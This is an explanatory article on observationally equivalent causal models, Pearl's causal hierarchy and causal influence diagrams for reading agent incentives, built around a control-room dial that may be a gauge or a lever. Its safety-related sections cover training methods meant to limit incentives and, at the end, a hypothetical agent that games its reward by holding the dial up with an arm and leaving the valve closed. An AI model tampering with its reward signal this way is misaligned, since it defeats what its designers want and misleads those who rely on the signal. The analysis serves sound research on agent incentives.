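# When observationally equivalent causal models disagree about what an agent can control

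## Causal models and the ways they can fit the same data

A causal model describes mathematically which things in a system cause which others. Scientists use causal models to predict what a drug, a tax or a repair will do, and any agent that chooses actions for their effects relies on one, at least implicitly. Data rarely fit only one model. Two models can assign the same probability to everything an agent has recorded and still predict different effects for an action nobody has taken yet. Such models are observationally equivalent with respect to those records, and collecting more records of the same kind will not help anyone choose between them.

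Suppose a control room has a dial that usually points up when the pressure in a pipe is right. If the pressure moves the dial, pushing the dial up by hand doesn't change the pressure, but if the dial is really a lever that sets the pressure, pushing it up corrects the problem. Someone who has only watched the room can't tell which is true, so they can't tell whether a push would fix the pressure, waste effort or fool whoever reads the dial.

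### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the standard formalism for causal models. Its qualitative part is the causal graph, a diagram without loops in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents.

A structural causal model adds functions and probabilities to a causal graph. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as background variables whose values are set outside the model, observed variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function takes the variable's parents and some background variables and returns its value. All the randomness comes from the background variables. Once they have values, the functions determine the observed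 variables one after another. When two functions share a background variable, that variable is a hidden common cause, which affects two observed variables and so makes them correlated.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside. It replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happened to equal x, can therefore differ from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody makes X equal x, because the value of X is evidence about its usual causes only when nobody has forced it.

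Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a drug that appears beneficial in patient records but lowers survival overall. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant people, 95% have high blood pressure, and no one without the resistance does. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. Yet giving the drug to everyone would leave 25% alive, while withholding it from everyone would leave 40% alive. The records are accurate, but about three quarters of the treated patients are resistant, so comparing treated with untreated patients mostly compares resistant people with the rest.

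The reversal can be more extreme. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic that reserves the better of two treatments for the oldest fifth of its patients, who do not recover on either one. Its observed recovery rate is therefore zero. If every patient received it, 40% would recover, more than with the alternative.

### Which graphs imply the same independences

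Even without numbers, a causal graph implies conditional independences in the data. A is independent of C given B if, once B is known, learning A does not change the probability of C.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, start from four small graphs. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A is independent of C given B, and they imply nothing else. Bayes' rule turns the probabilities that one of these graphs needs into the probabilities that another needs, so whatever data one can fit, the others can fit too. The graph A → B ← C is different. It makes A and C independent to begin with and, typically, dependent once B is known. (A flat battery and an empty tank have nothing to do with each other, but if the car won't start, finding the tank full makes the flat battery more likely.)

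A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like B in that last graph, is a collider. The collider is unshielded if no arrow joins the two variables that point into it. Causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences among the observed variables, and Verma and Pearl's theorem gives a test that one can carry out by eye. Two graphs with no hidden variables are Markov equivalent if and only if

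- they have the same adjacencies, meaning that the same pairs of variables have an arrow between them in one direction or the other, and
- they have the same unshielded colliders.

Only unshielded colliders count in this test. If an arrow already joins A and C, conditioning on other variables cannot make them independent, so a collider between them does not change the list of independencies. For graphs that summarise hidden common causes, Park and Lee state a version of the test with a third condition, which concerns whether a particular variable on certain longer paths is a collider.

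Markov equivalence sometimes leaves little ambiguity about the causal graph. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2019) cites an enumeration of all graphs with up to ten variables, in which a Markov equivalence class contains about four graphs on average and about a quarter of the classes contain only one. The paper's own results concern random graphs in which each pair of variables has an even chance of being adjacent. As variables are added to these graphs, the expected logarithm of the class size levels off at a value that corresponds to about eleven graphs or fewer. However, these counts exclude graphs with hidden common causes, which an agent can seldom justify ruling out. Even in a class of two, the graphs can disagree about the effect of an action that matters to the agent.

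### The dial that may be a gauge or a lever

In the control room, the agent operates a valve D, which is closed (0) or open (1). W=1 means the pressure is right, and S=1 means the dial is up. The long-run frequencies for each valve setting are as follows.

| | Pressure right, dial up | Pressure right, dial down | Pressure wrong, dial up | Pressure wrong, dial down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closed (D=0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
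| Valve open (D=1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Opening the valve raises the probability that the pressure is right from 0.5 to 0.7. When the valve is closed and the dial is up, the pressure is right with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

In the gauge model, the pressure moves the dial. The arrows are D → W → S, plus D → S because the valve also disturbs the dial directly (through vibration, say). With the valve closed, the pressure is right with probability 0.5, and the dial then goes up with probability 0.8 if the pressure is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Multiplying these probabilities gives the first row of the table. In the lever model, the dial moves the pressure, and the arrows are D → S → W, plus D → W. With the valve closed, the dial is up with probability 0.5, and the pressure is then right with probability 0.8 if the dial is up and 0.2 if it is down. This gives the same row. Both models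 produce the open-valve row in the same way, with 0.7 in place of 0.5, 6/7 in place of 0.8 and 1/3 in place of 0.2.

The two graphs satisfy Verma and Pearl's test for Markov equivalence because every pair of variables is adjacent in both, so neither graph can contain an unshielded collider. There are six ways to draw arrows without loops among three variables that are all adjacent, and all six graphs are Markov equivalent. Since the agent sets the valve, D has to come first, so only the direction of the arrow between the gauge and the lever remains open.

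In the hidden-cause model, the valve and an unseen factor H each affect both the dial and the pressure, but no arrow connects the dial and the pressure. One version that reproduces the table exactly lets H take the values 1 to 10 with equal probability. With the valve closed, values 1 to 4 produce right pressure and a raised dial, 5 produces right pressure and a lowered dial, 6 produces wrong pressure and a raised dial, and 7 to 10 produce wrong pressure and a lowered dial. With the valve open, the ranges for the same four outcomes become 1 to 6, 7, 8, and 9 to 10.

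Suppose somebody forces the dial up while the valve is closed. We can calculate the effect using what Schulte and Poupart call the truncation semantics in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024). Without an intervention, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable, which is the probability of that variable's value given its parents. An intervention on S deletes the factor for S and keeps the others.

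- In the gauge model the factors are P(W | D) and P(S | W, D). Deleting the factor for S leaves P(W=1 | D=0) = 0.5.
- In the lever model the factors are P(S | D) and P(W | S, D). Deleting the factor for S leaves P(W=1 | S=1, D=0) = 0.8.
- In the hidden-cause model W depends only on D and H, and the intervention touches neither. Five of the ten values of H give right pressure, so the chance is 0.5.

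The same reasoning covers an intervention that forces the pressure to be right, with the roles of W and S exchanged.

| | Gauge | Lever | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of right pressure when the agent opens the valve | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of right pressure, valve closed, when someone sees the dial up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of right pressure, valve closed, when someone forces the dial up | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
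| Chance of a raised dial, valve closed, when someone forces the pressure right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that treats "the dial is up" as equivalent to "I have put the dial up" will get 0.8 either way, which is right only if the dial controls the outcome.

### Five grades of agreement

When people say that two causal models "fit the same data," they can mean at least five different kinds of agreement.

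Agreement on independences is the weakest kind of agreement between models, because it covers which variables are independent but not how strongly the others are related. A dial that is right eight times in ten and one that is right six times in ten can have the same graph, and therefore every independence it implies, but a week of readings would be enough to tell them apart.

Two causal models agree on the observational distribution when they give the same probability to every combination of observed values. Markov equivalent graphs without hidden variables can always be given parameters that make them agree, but the effects of actions may still differ. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain X → Z → Y with its reversal Y → Z → X, with matching error rates on the links. If each link copies its input wrongly one time in ten, the two models generate identical data. Forcing X to 1 makes Y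 equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the chain that starts at X, and 0.5 in the chain that ends there.

Models whose graphs are not Markov equivalent can also match on the whole distribution if some of the dependencies cancel out. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are independent, with each of the four combinations making up a quarter of the data. In one model that fits, treatment has no effect on recovery. In another, the treatment would cure some patients who ordinarily never receive it, and forcing treatment on everyone raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. So one variable can affect another even when the two are uncorrelated. Verma and Pearl regard such cancellations as contrived, and cite other researchers' result that the cancellations have measure zero under reasonable assumptions. Many methods for learning graphs from data assume that no cancellation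 has happened, an assumption known as faithfulness.

The next grade is agreement under every policy, where a policy is a rule that takes what an agent observes and returns its decision. This is the right comparison for an agent that already acts, because it has experimental data on its own decisions. Schulte and Poupart prove the underlying lemma that, for anyone who observes all the direct causes of an action, the probability of an outcome given the action equals its probability given do(action). In their example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is unfit, which is half the time. A coach who cannot observe the player's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders a shot from close range, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because the player is injured half the time. The player knows whether they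 are injured, so for a healthy player at close range, the chance is one half under both observation and intervention.

Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent is transparent to itself, meaning that it is aware of the causes of its own actions. This is a reasonable idealisation for a program that learns from its own trials and keeps its inputs. It fails for a program trained on the logs of another system that had an extra sensor, because that program is in the same position as the coach. Choosing some actions at random avoids the problem, since a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's health.

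Given this premise, the agent has nothing left to learn about the valve's overall effect on the pressure and the dial. All three models give the same distribution of D, W and S for every rule the agent could use to set D. The agent still doesn't know what would happen if something other than the usual causes set the dial or the pressure. It can run the valve well for years without finding out, but the question starts to matter once the agent has an arm that can reach the dial.

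*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents pairs of causal influence diagrams that represent the same situation. These diagrams are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. In one pair, only one diagram has an arrow from a variable X to the utility. In another, the arrow between two variables points in opposite directions in the two diagrams. Both diagrams in a pair give identical joint distributions whatever policy the agent follows, but they imply different incentives.

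Agreement under a listed set of interventions generalises this. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) defines two graphs as equivalent for a list of experiments if they can produce the same collections of distributions across the whole list. A claim of equivalence therefore has to specify the list. If the list contains only experiments on the valve, all three dial models are equivalent. If it also includes forcing the dial, the lever model can be distinguished from the other two, but the gauge and hidden-cause models still agree on every experiment in the list. Distinguishing those two requires an experiment on the pressure.

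Two models can even agree under every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. For example, the dial in the gauge model could have either of two faults when the valve is closed. In one version, the dial is jammed up a fifth of the time, jammed down a fifth of the time, and otherwise correct. In the other, it never jams but reads backwards a fifth of the time. In both versions, the dial is up with probability 0.8 when the pressure is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so if the versions also match with the valve open, no experiment on the valve, pressure or dial can distinguish them. But they disagree about how likely it is that a dial that was up when the pressure was right would also have been up if the pressure had been wrong. In the first version, the probability is 0.2/0.8, or one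 quarter, which is the chance that the dial was jammed up. In the second, it is zero, because the dial must have been reading correctly.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe two medical models in which half of all patients recover with treatment and half recover without it. If a treated patient dies, that patient would certainly have died without treatment in one model and would certainly have lived in the other. No trial that assigns each patient to one arm can settle which model is right. Schulte and Poupart find that even an agent that learns from its own actions can't settle hindsight questions, such as what would have happened if a player who passed and failed to score had taken a shot. Park and Lee study systems where an experimenter can learn some counterfactual quantities by feeding different versions of one input to different mechanisms in the same unit, but this takes special equipment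 that most agents don't have.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues show that cases like the dial are the norm. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what happens under interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). For a given true model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the true one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, a complete record of correlations would determine the result of every experiment. They prove, in the causal hierarchy theorem, that the layers almost never collapse.

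"Almost never" has a technical meaning here. If models with the same answers to all three kinds of question are counted as one, the structural causal models over a fixed, finite set of observed variables form a space where volume can be defined. The models in which any collapse occurs have zero volume. Equivalently, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space has zero probability of having a collapse.

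Bareinboim and colleagues have a stronger result for the step from seeing to doing, which is that collapse never happens. If the true model contains any correlation, there is a rival model that fits the observational data perfectly, in which a single hidden variable determines all the observed ones and no observed variable affects any other. The hidden-cause model of the dial is a rival of this kind, applied to the dial and the pressure with the valve left alone. If the true model contains no correlation, one can add an effect that the data do not show, as in the example of the patients who never receive the treatment that would cure them.

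There are exceptions at the step from doing to imagining, where experiments do settle the counterfactuals. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y copies X. Experiments then show that Y always equals whatever X is set to, so models that agree on the experiments can't disagree about any counterfactual. The general argument that experiments leave counterfactuals open works by altering, with some small probability, how individual cases would respond, in a way that cancels out in every experiment. That can't be done here, because any case in which Y failed to copy X would change the result of some experiment.

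Models in a set of zero volume can still occur. A sound wire is close to a perfect copy, and engineers make wires on purpose, so the models of built things are hardly a random draw from the space of all models. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the result that does not depend on a measure of volume. They show that the models with a collapse form a "meager" set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense, and that no amount of statistical evidence could verify that the true model is in it. Statistical data therefore cannot confirm any assumption strong enough to get from experimental results to counterfactuals in general, even when the time order of the variables is known.

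The theorem guarantees only that at least one question at the higher layer stays open, not that all of them do. The agent still knows the valve's effect on the pressure, which is a causal fact. The theorem also covers all models, with no restriction on hidden causes or the shape of the functions. Ibeling and Icard point to a known result for a narrower class: if there are no hidden common causes, every function is linear, and the noise is not normally distributed, then observational data alone determine the model. Bareinboim and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to state one's assumptions, and devote the second half of their work to what one can infer from an assumed causal graph.

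For the dial, this means that the agent cannot decide between 0.5 and 0.8 from a log of valve settings, pressures and readings, however long the log is. It has to push the dial and watch the pressure, or find out how the device was built.

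## How models with the same data assign different incentives to control

An agent that wants the right pressure and can only control the valve will open it whether the dial is a gauge or a lever. If the dial is a lever, some of the valve's effect on the pressure passes through the dial, so an agent that could also move the dial would have a reason to do so. If the dial is a gauge, it goes up only as a by-product, and the agent would gain nothing by moving it.

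Several researchers have tried to infer what an agent has reason to control from a diagram of its situation, ideally before anyone builds the agent. The method is convenient because it needs only the diagram's arrows and no numbers, but this also means that one wrong arrow can give the wrong answer, even when the diagram fits all the data.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram as a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and structure nodes are all the other variables. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

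Calculations also require a function for every node except the decision, and a random input for every node, all independent of one another. The agent's policy supplies the decision's function, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model where interventions have their usual meaning. Because the random inputs must be independent, they can't include a hidden common cause, so a modeller has to draw it as a structure node that the agent doesn't observe. The definitions below are for a single decision.

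One of the paper's examples is a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. It bases its choice on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts then influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the resulting opinions.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from a causal graph. For each variable that contributes some value of its own, the algorithm adds a value node with arrows from that variable and from the variable's direct effects. Because the causal graph is an input, whoever runs the algorithm on the control room must already have decided where that graph's arrows go, and so have chosen between the gauge and the lever.

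### Three incentives

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing X's function as well as its own policy. The new function may use X's parents in the graph, so the agent can make X track its causes more closely as well as force it to a fixed value. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, give the example of a firm that sees a forecast of demand before it decides how much to stock. Making the forecast more accurate helps the firm, but forcing it to read "highest demand" doesn't, because the forecast then carries no information about the real demand. They call the gain from the best fixed value the "value of do", which is zero here although the value of control is positive.

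A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, in some circumstances, forcing X to some value would change the decision with the policy held fixed. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender affects nothing relevant. Race therefore has a response incentive even though it isn't an input to the predictor, while gender is an input but has no response incentive. Removing the school from the inputs eliminates the response incentive on race.

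Neither definition captures whether the agent can use its decision to influence X for a purpose. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about. An instrumental control incentive requires X to be both useful and within reach. Write X(d) for the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d, and U[X(d)] for the utility that would follow if X took that value while everything else responded to the actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation o and some alternative decision d such that

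E(U[X(d)] | o) ≠ E(U | o).

Carey and colleagues apply this to a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would affect both attendance and test results. They test for an incentive on attendance by supposing that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been online. If this changes the expected test results, the lecturer's decision works partly through attendance. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the same test as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. Because the definition uses "≠" rather than "<", it doesn't specify which way the agent would like to move X.

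For each incentive, Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that one can check by looking at the diagram.

| Incentive on X | Question | Directed path required |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | Would the agent gain from choosing how X behaves? | From X to a utility node, after pruning |
| Response incentive | Would forcing X change the decision under every optimal policy? | From X to the decision, after pruning |
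| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | From the decision through X to a utility node |

Pruning deletes the information links that can't help the agent. A link can't help if the graph makes the observed variable independent of every utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations. In the university example, the link from gender can't help. In the recommender example, the user's original opinions have a path to the clicks, so controlling them could be valuable, but the system chooses the posts too late to affect them. The influenced opinions lie between the posts and the clicks, so the system may have an instrumental control incentive on them. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

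### What it means for a graph to admit an incentive

The criteria use only the graph, so they can't establish that a particular agent has an incentive. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. If the graph lacks the required path, no model with that graph has the incentive. Otherwise, whether a model has the incentive depends on its functions and probabilities.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, acknowledge that graphical criteria can overstate incentives for this reason, but they expect this to be rare. They cite a theorem that almost all probability distributions on a graph show the dependences the graph permits, and suggest that it would carry over to incentives. That is plausible for instrumental control, where the incentive vanishes only if two expected utilities match exactly,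 but it looks wrong for incentives that depend on a change of decision. Suppose a forecast moves the chance of rain between 0.7 and 0.8, and the agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 0.5. The forecast is informative but never changes what the agent does. This would still be true if all these numbers were slightly different, so such models occupy a nonzero volume of the space of models.

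Safety arguments mostly rely on a path being absent from the graph, in which case the guarantee holds for every model with that graph. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares two diagrams of an agent in an environment with a "delicate" variable Z, which the designers don't want the agent to manipulate. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z in one diagram but not in the other, where Z does not influence the reward.

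*MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that optimises each action for the current step only, with an added reward for an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained with MONA has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. The proof assumes a diagram in which nothing later affects the reward for that step. If the overseer waited to see an action's results before approving it, the diagram would be missing an arrow from later states to that reward, and the agent would again have a control incentive on those states.

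Even a correct diagram can mislead when several parts of a system adapt to each other. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions to get a high score from a critic, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The actor's utility depends only on the score, so by the criterion for a single decision, it has no incentive to control the state of the environment. But the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned to score actions by what they lead to.

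### Pairs of diagrams that fit the same data

Everitt and colleagues give their pairs of matching diagrams in an appendix. In one pair, the decision affects X in both diagrams, but only one diagram has an arrow from X to the utility.

For example, a button (D) switches on a relay (X), after which a door opens. The agent's utility (U) is 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. The current may run through the relay to the door, which gives the graph D → X → U, or the button may be wired directly to the door while the relay only clicks, which gives X ← D → U. If the agent presses the button with probability p, then under either wiring the relay switches on and the door opens with probability p, and neither happens otherwise, so no choice of p can distinguish the wirings.

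The optimal policy is to press. The test for an instrumental control incentive on the relay keeps the button pressed but gives the relay the state it would have had without the press, which is off. The utility drops from 1 to 0 if the current runs through the relay, but stays at 1 if the button is wired to the door. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the relay only when the current runs through it.

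The relay doesn't yet have positive value of control under either wiring, because the agent can already get the maximum utility by pressing the button. The graph D → X → U admits value of control, but this model with that graph doesn't have it. That changes if each press lowers the agent's utility by 0.4. The utility is then X − 0.4D if the current runs through the relay, and 0.6D if it doesn't. In both cases pressing yields 0.6 and not pressing yields 0, so the two models still predict the same data. But an agent that could switch the relay directly would get 1 without pressing under the relay wiring, and would gain nothing from that control under the direct wiring.

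The other pair in the appendix differs in the direction of the arrow between X and another variable, Y. Suppose X and Y are lamps that always show the same colour, red or green with equal probability. The agent sees lamp X and calls its colour, receiving a utility of 2 for correctly calling red and 1 for correctly calling green. Its best policy is to call what it sees, which has an expected utility of 1.5. If Y determines X's colour, forcing Y to red turns X red and makes the agent call red. Y therefore has a response incentive, and control over Y would raise the expected utility to 2. If X determines Y's colour, forcing Y changes neither the call nor the utility, so Y has no response incentive and no value of control. Any given policy for calling colours produces the same records under both arrangements.

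Carey and colleagues cite other researchers' argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say the result applies to some incentives and leave it to future work to establish which. The relay and lamp examples seem to show that it applies to the three incentives defined here, at least when the data consist of what happened under various policies. If the same data are compatible with both having and lacking an incentive, no method can determine from those data alone whether the incentive exists.

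### When noise exposes the difference

The relay and the lamps both involve perfect copying, but it matters only for the relay. The graph D → X → U implies that the door is independent of the button once we know the state of the relay. The graph X ← D → U implies that the door is independent of the relay once we know whether anyone pressed the button. These are different claims, and the two graphs aren't Markov equivalent because they have different adjacencies. Both claims hold here only because the relay always matches the button, so that anyone who knows the state of one already knows the state of the other. (So faithfulness can fail through perfect copying as well as through cancellation.)

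A little noise in the relay is therefore enough to tell the wirings apart. Suppose the relay sticks in the off position one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the door. A single button press while the relay is stuck would then show which wiring is in place, because the door stays shut if the current runs through the relay and opens if it doesn't.

Noise in the relay can distinguish the two wirings only if it doesn't also affect the door by some other route. Suppose the relay never sticks, but power cuts disable both the relay and the door one time in ten. When the agent presses the button, the relay switches on and the door opens with probability 0.9, and neither happens with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same under both wirings, so the hidden common cause makes them indistinguishable, as perfect copying did before. More frequent or irregular power cuts wouldn't change this.

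With the lamps, noise doesn't help show which one drives the other, even if it is independent of everything else. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so both can fit the records however often the lamps disagree. A source of variation known to act directly on only one lamp would help. If a switch directly affects only Y, it will be correlated with X if X copies Y, but not if Y copies X.

The gauge and the lever are like the lamps in this respect. The dial is already noisy, agreeing with the pressure only eight times in ten, and we still can't tell from that noise which way the arrow points.

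### Incentives in the control room

Suppose first that the agent's utility is 1 if the pressure is right and 0 if it is wrong. The valve directly affects the pressure in all three models, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the pressure in all three, but the models differ on whether it has one on the dial.

In the lever model there is a path from the valve through the dial to the pressure and on to the utility. With the valve open, the dial is up 70% of the time, and the expected utility is 0.7. Now keep the valve open but let the dial behave as if the valve were closed, so that it is up only half the time. The pressure still follows the probabilities for an open valve, which are 6/7 when the dial is up and 1/3 when it is down. The expected utility becomes

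0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.595.

Opening the valve is worth 0.2 in total, of which 0.105 comes through the dial's effect on the pressure. This calculation assumes, as the definition requires, that the random inputs to the dial and the pressure are independent. In the gauge model, and in the hidden-cause model with the unseen factor drawn as a node, no path leads from the dial to the pressure, so changing how the dial behaves leaves the expected utility at 0.7.

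If the utility copies the dial instead, the two variables swap roles. Only the gauge model has a path from the valve through the pressure to the dial. The numbers are the same because the dial and the pressure are interchangeable in the data.

| Expected utility with the valve open | Gauge | Lever | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility copies the pressure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ... and the dial behaves as if the valve were closed | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
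| ... and the agent controls the dial | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Utility copies the dial | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ... and the pressure behaves as if the valve were closed | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ... and the agent controls the pressure | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The differences matter to people who want to change the system. An engineer who shields the dial from the valve loses nothing if the dial is a gauge, but loses about half of the valve's benefit if it is a lever. A manager who rewards the agent for a raised dial, hoping to get the right pressure, gives the agent a reason to influence the pressure only if the dial is a gauge.

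In the hidden-cause model, the unseen factor has value of control. Seven of its ten values give the right pressure when the valve is open, so being able to set the factor would raise the expected utility of an agent that wants the right pressure from 0.7 to 1. But the valve doesn't influence the factor, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the dial even if the dial isn't its reason for opening the valve. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention an alternative test, due to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, of whether the agent would act differently if its decision didn't influence the variable. The two tests have the same graphical condition but can give different results for a particular model. In the lever model, suppose the dial always behaved as if the valve were closed. Opening the valve would still give 0.595 against 0.5, so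 the agent would still open it, and the dial fails the test. If opening the valve carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would normally still open it (0.6 against 0.5), but it would not without the dial's contribution (0.495 against 0.5), so the dial would pass. The second test seems more useful for predicting behaviour, since an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something that makes no difference to what it does.

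Response incentives require an agent that observes something, so consider an alarm that reads the dial while the valve stays closed. It gets 1 for sounding when the pressure is wrong or staying silent when it is right, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to sound when the dial is down, which is correct 80% of the time in all three models. Now suppose a pipe bursts and forces the pressure to be wrong. In the gauge model, the burst brings the dial down with probability 0.8, and the alarm sounds. In the other two models, the burst doesn't affect the dial, so the alarm sounds half the time, just as it would without the burst. Only the gauge model has a response incentive on the pressure, so an alarm that is right 80% of the time in the records may not respond to the pressure.

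### How much causal content a diagram needs

Everitt and colleagues require every arrow among the variables to be causal. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter had earlier proposed a weaker requirement that both diagrams in each of the appendix's pairs meet.

Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, which dates from 1994, start from what people use causality for rather than what it is. They say people use it to predict the effects of their decisions, so they define causes relative to a set of available decisions. A set of variables C is a cause of x if the decisions can't change x without also changing something in C, and no smaller set meets this condition. They call an influence diagram causal if the decisions can't change any variable without changing at least one of its parents.

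Heckerman and Shachter's definition still requires more than fitting the data. If you bet on a fair coin toss, your chance of winning is one half whichever way you bet, so a diagram that only has to represent probabilities can leave out both the coin and any arrow from the bet to the win. But on any particular toss, switching your bet would have changed whether you won, so their definition requires the arrow.

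With perfect copying, however, the definition can't distinguish the two wirings of the door. If pressing the button is the only decision, the agent can't change the relay without changing the door, or the door without changing the relay, so each counts as a cause of the other, whichever way the current runs. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter discuss a similar case, in which matching the coin and winning the bet cause each other. They note that "any hint of uncertainty" breaks the symmetry, for example if the person who tosses the coin might cheat. A new decision that affected winning without affecting whether the bet matched the coin would also break it.

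With the dial, all three diagrams satisfy their definition, so it does not constrain the disputed arrow. In each diagram, the valve is a parent of both the dial and the pressure. Since the valve is the agent's only decision, the agent cannot change the dial or the pressure without changing the valve, which is one of its parents.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the weaker notion misstates incentives, and the examples support them if incentives are read directly off the diagram. But Heckerman and Shachter instead define value of control by adding an explicit decision that intervenes on the variable, and they require that this decision affect other things only through that variable. They illustrate this with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The wish was not a direct intervention on wealth, so a diagram that treats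 it as one leaves out the son's death.

The two notions agree again if we add such a decision to the control room, letting the agent push the dial up, push it down or leave it alone. If the dial is a lever, pushing it changes the pressure, which rules out the gauge diagram because that diagram has no path from the push to the pressure. If the dial is a gauge, the lever diagram is ruled out because it implies that a raised dial is equally good news whether it rose by itself or somebody pushed it. More generally, Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a minimal diagram includes decisions that can set each of a variable's parents, those parents are its causes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that adding a decision for every node makes a diagram fully causal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which interventions to allow for when nobody has specified them.

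Heckerman and Shachter have a good reason for making people specify interventions, because causal relationships can depend on which intervention is made. They describe a gas in a cylinder with a movable top. If you put weights on the top, you set the pressure, and the pressure determines the volume. If you fix the top in place, you set the volume, and the volume determines the pressure. You can't do both at once, so asking which way the arrow points only makes sense once you have said which you are doing. Some dials may also work this way. In another of their examples, giving somebody stolen money makes them wealthy, but if they know where the money came from, it may also affect their happiness directly. Writing do(wealth = high) leaves out how the person became wealthy.

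The weaker notion is enough for an agent that will only ever work the valve. Heckerman and Shachter say that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions, and that recognising causes has no benefit unless someone can intervene. A fully causal diagram would require settling the direction of an arrow that doesn't affect any decision the agent can make. The stronger notion is needed to work out what the agent would do with an arm, or what would happen if an engineer shielded the dial, because those interventions aren't yet among the agent's options. Instrumental control incentives also need the stronger notion, because their definition involves a valve that is open as far as the pressure is concerned and closed as far as the dial is concerned, and no agent has that option.

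The stronger notion requires knowing the arrows in the causal graph. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues listed this as a limitation, but argued that the arrows often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. For uncertain cases, Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 repeating the analysis for several possible structures. If an agent wants the right pressure, its incentive to influence the pressure holds in all three dial models, while its incentive to influence the dial depends on the lever model being correct. Park and Lee do something similar for interventions when they know a graph only up to Markov equivalence. Their algorithm searches for sets of variables on which intervening could be optimal in at least one of the remaining graphs.

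The 2019 paper adds that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. If the dial is a gauge but the agent models it as a lever, the true diagram contains no incentive to touch the dial, but the agent will still push it as soon as it can.

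## Tampering when a signal cannot be told apart from what it reports

Suppose the agent in the control room gets an arm that can reach the dial. Its designers want the right pressure, so they reward the agent whenever the dial is up. Opening the valve puts the dial up 70% of the time. Holding the dial up with the arm works every time, whichever model is true, so the agent will use the arm. Opening the valve then adds nothing to the agent's reward, and if there is any penalty for opening it, the agent will leave it closed.

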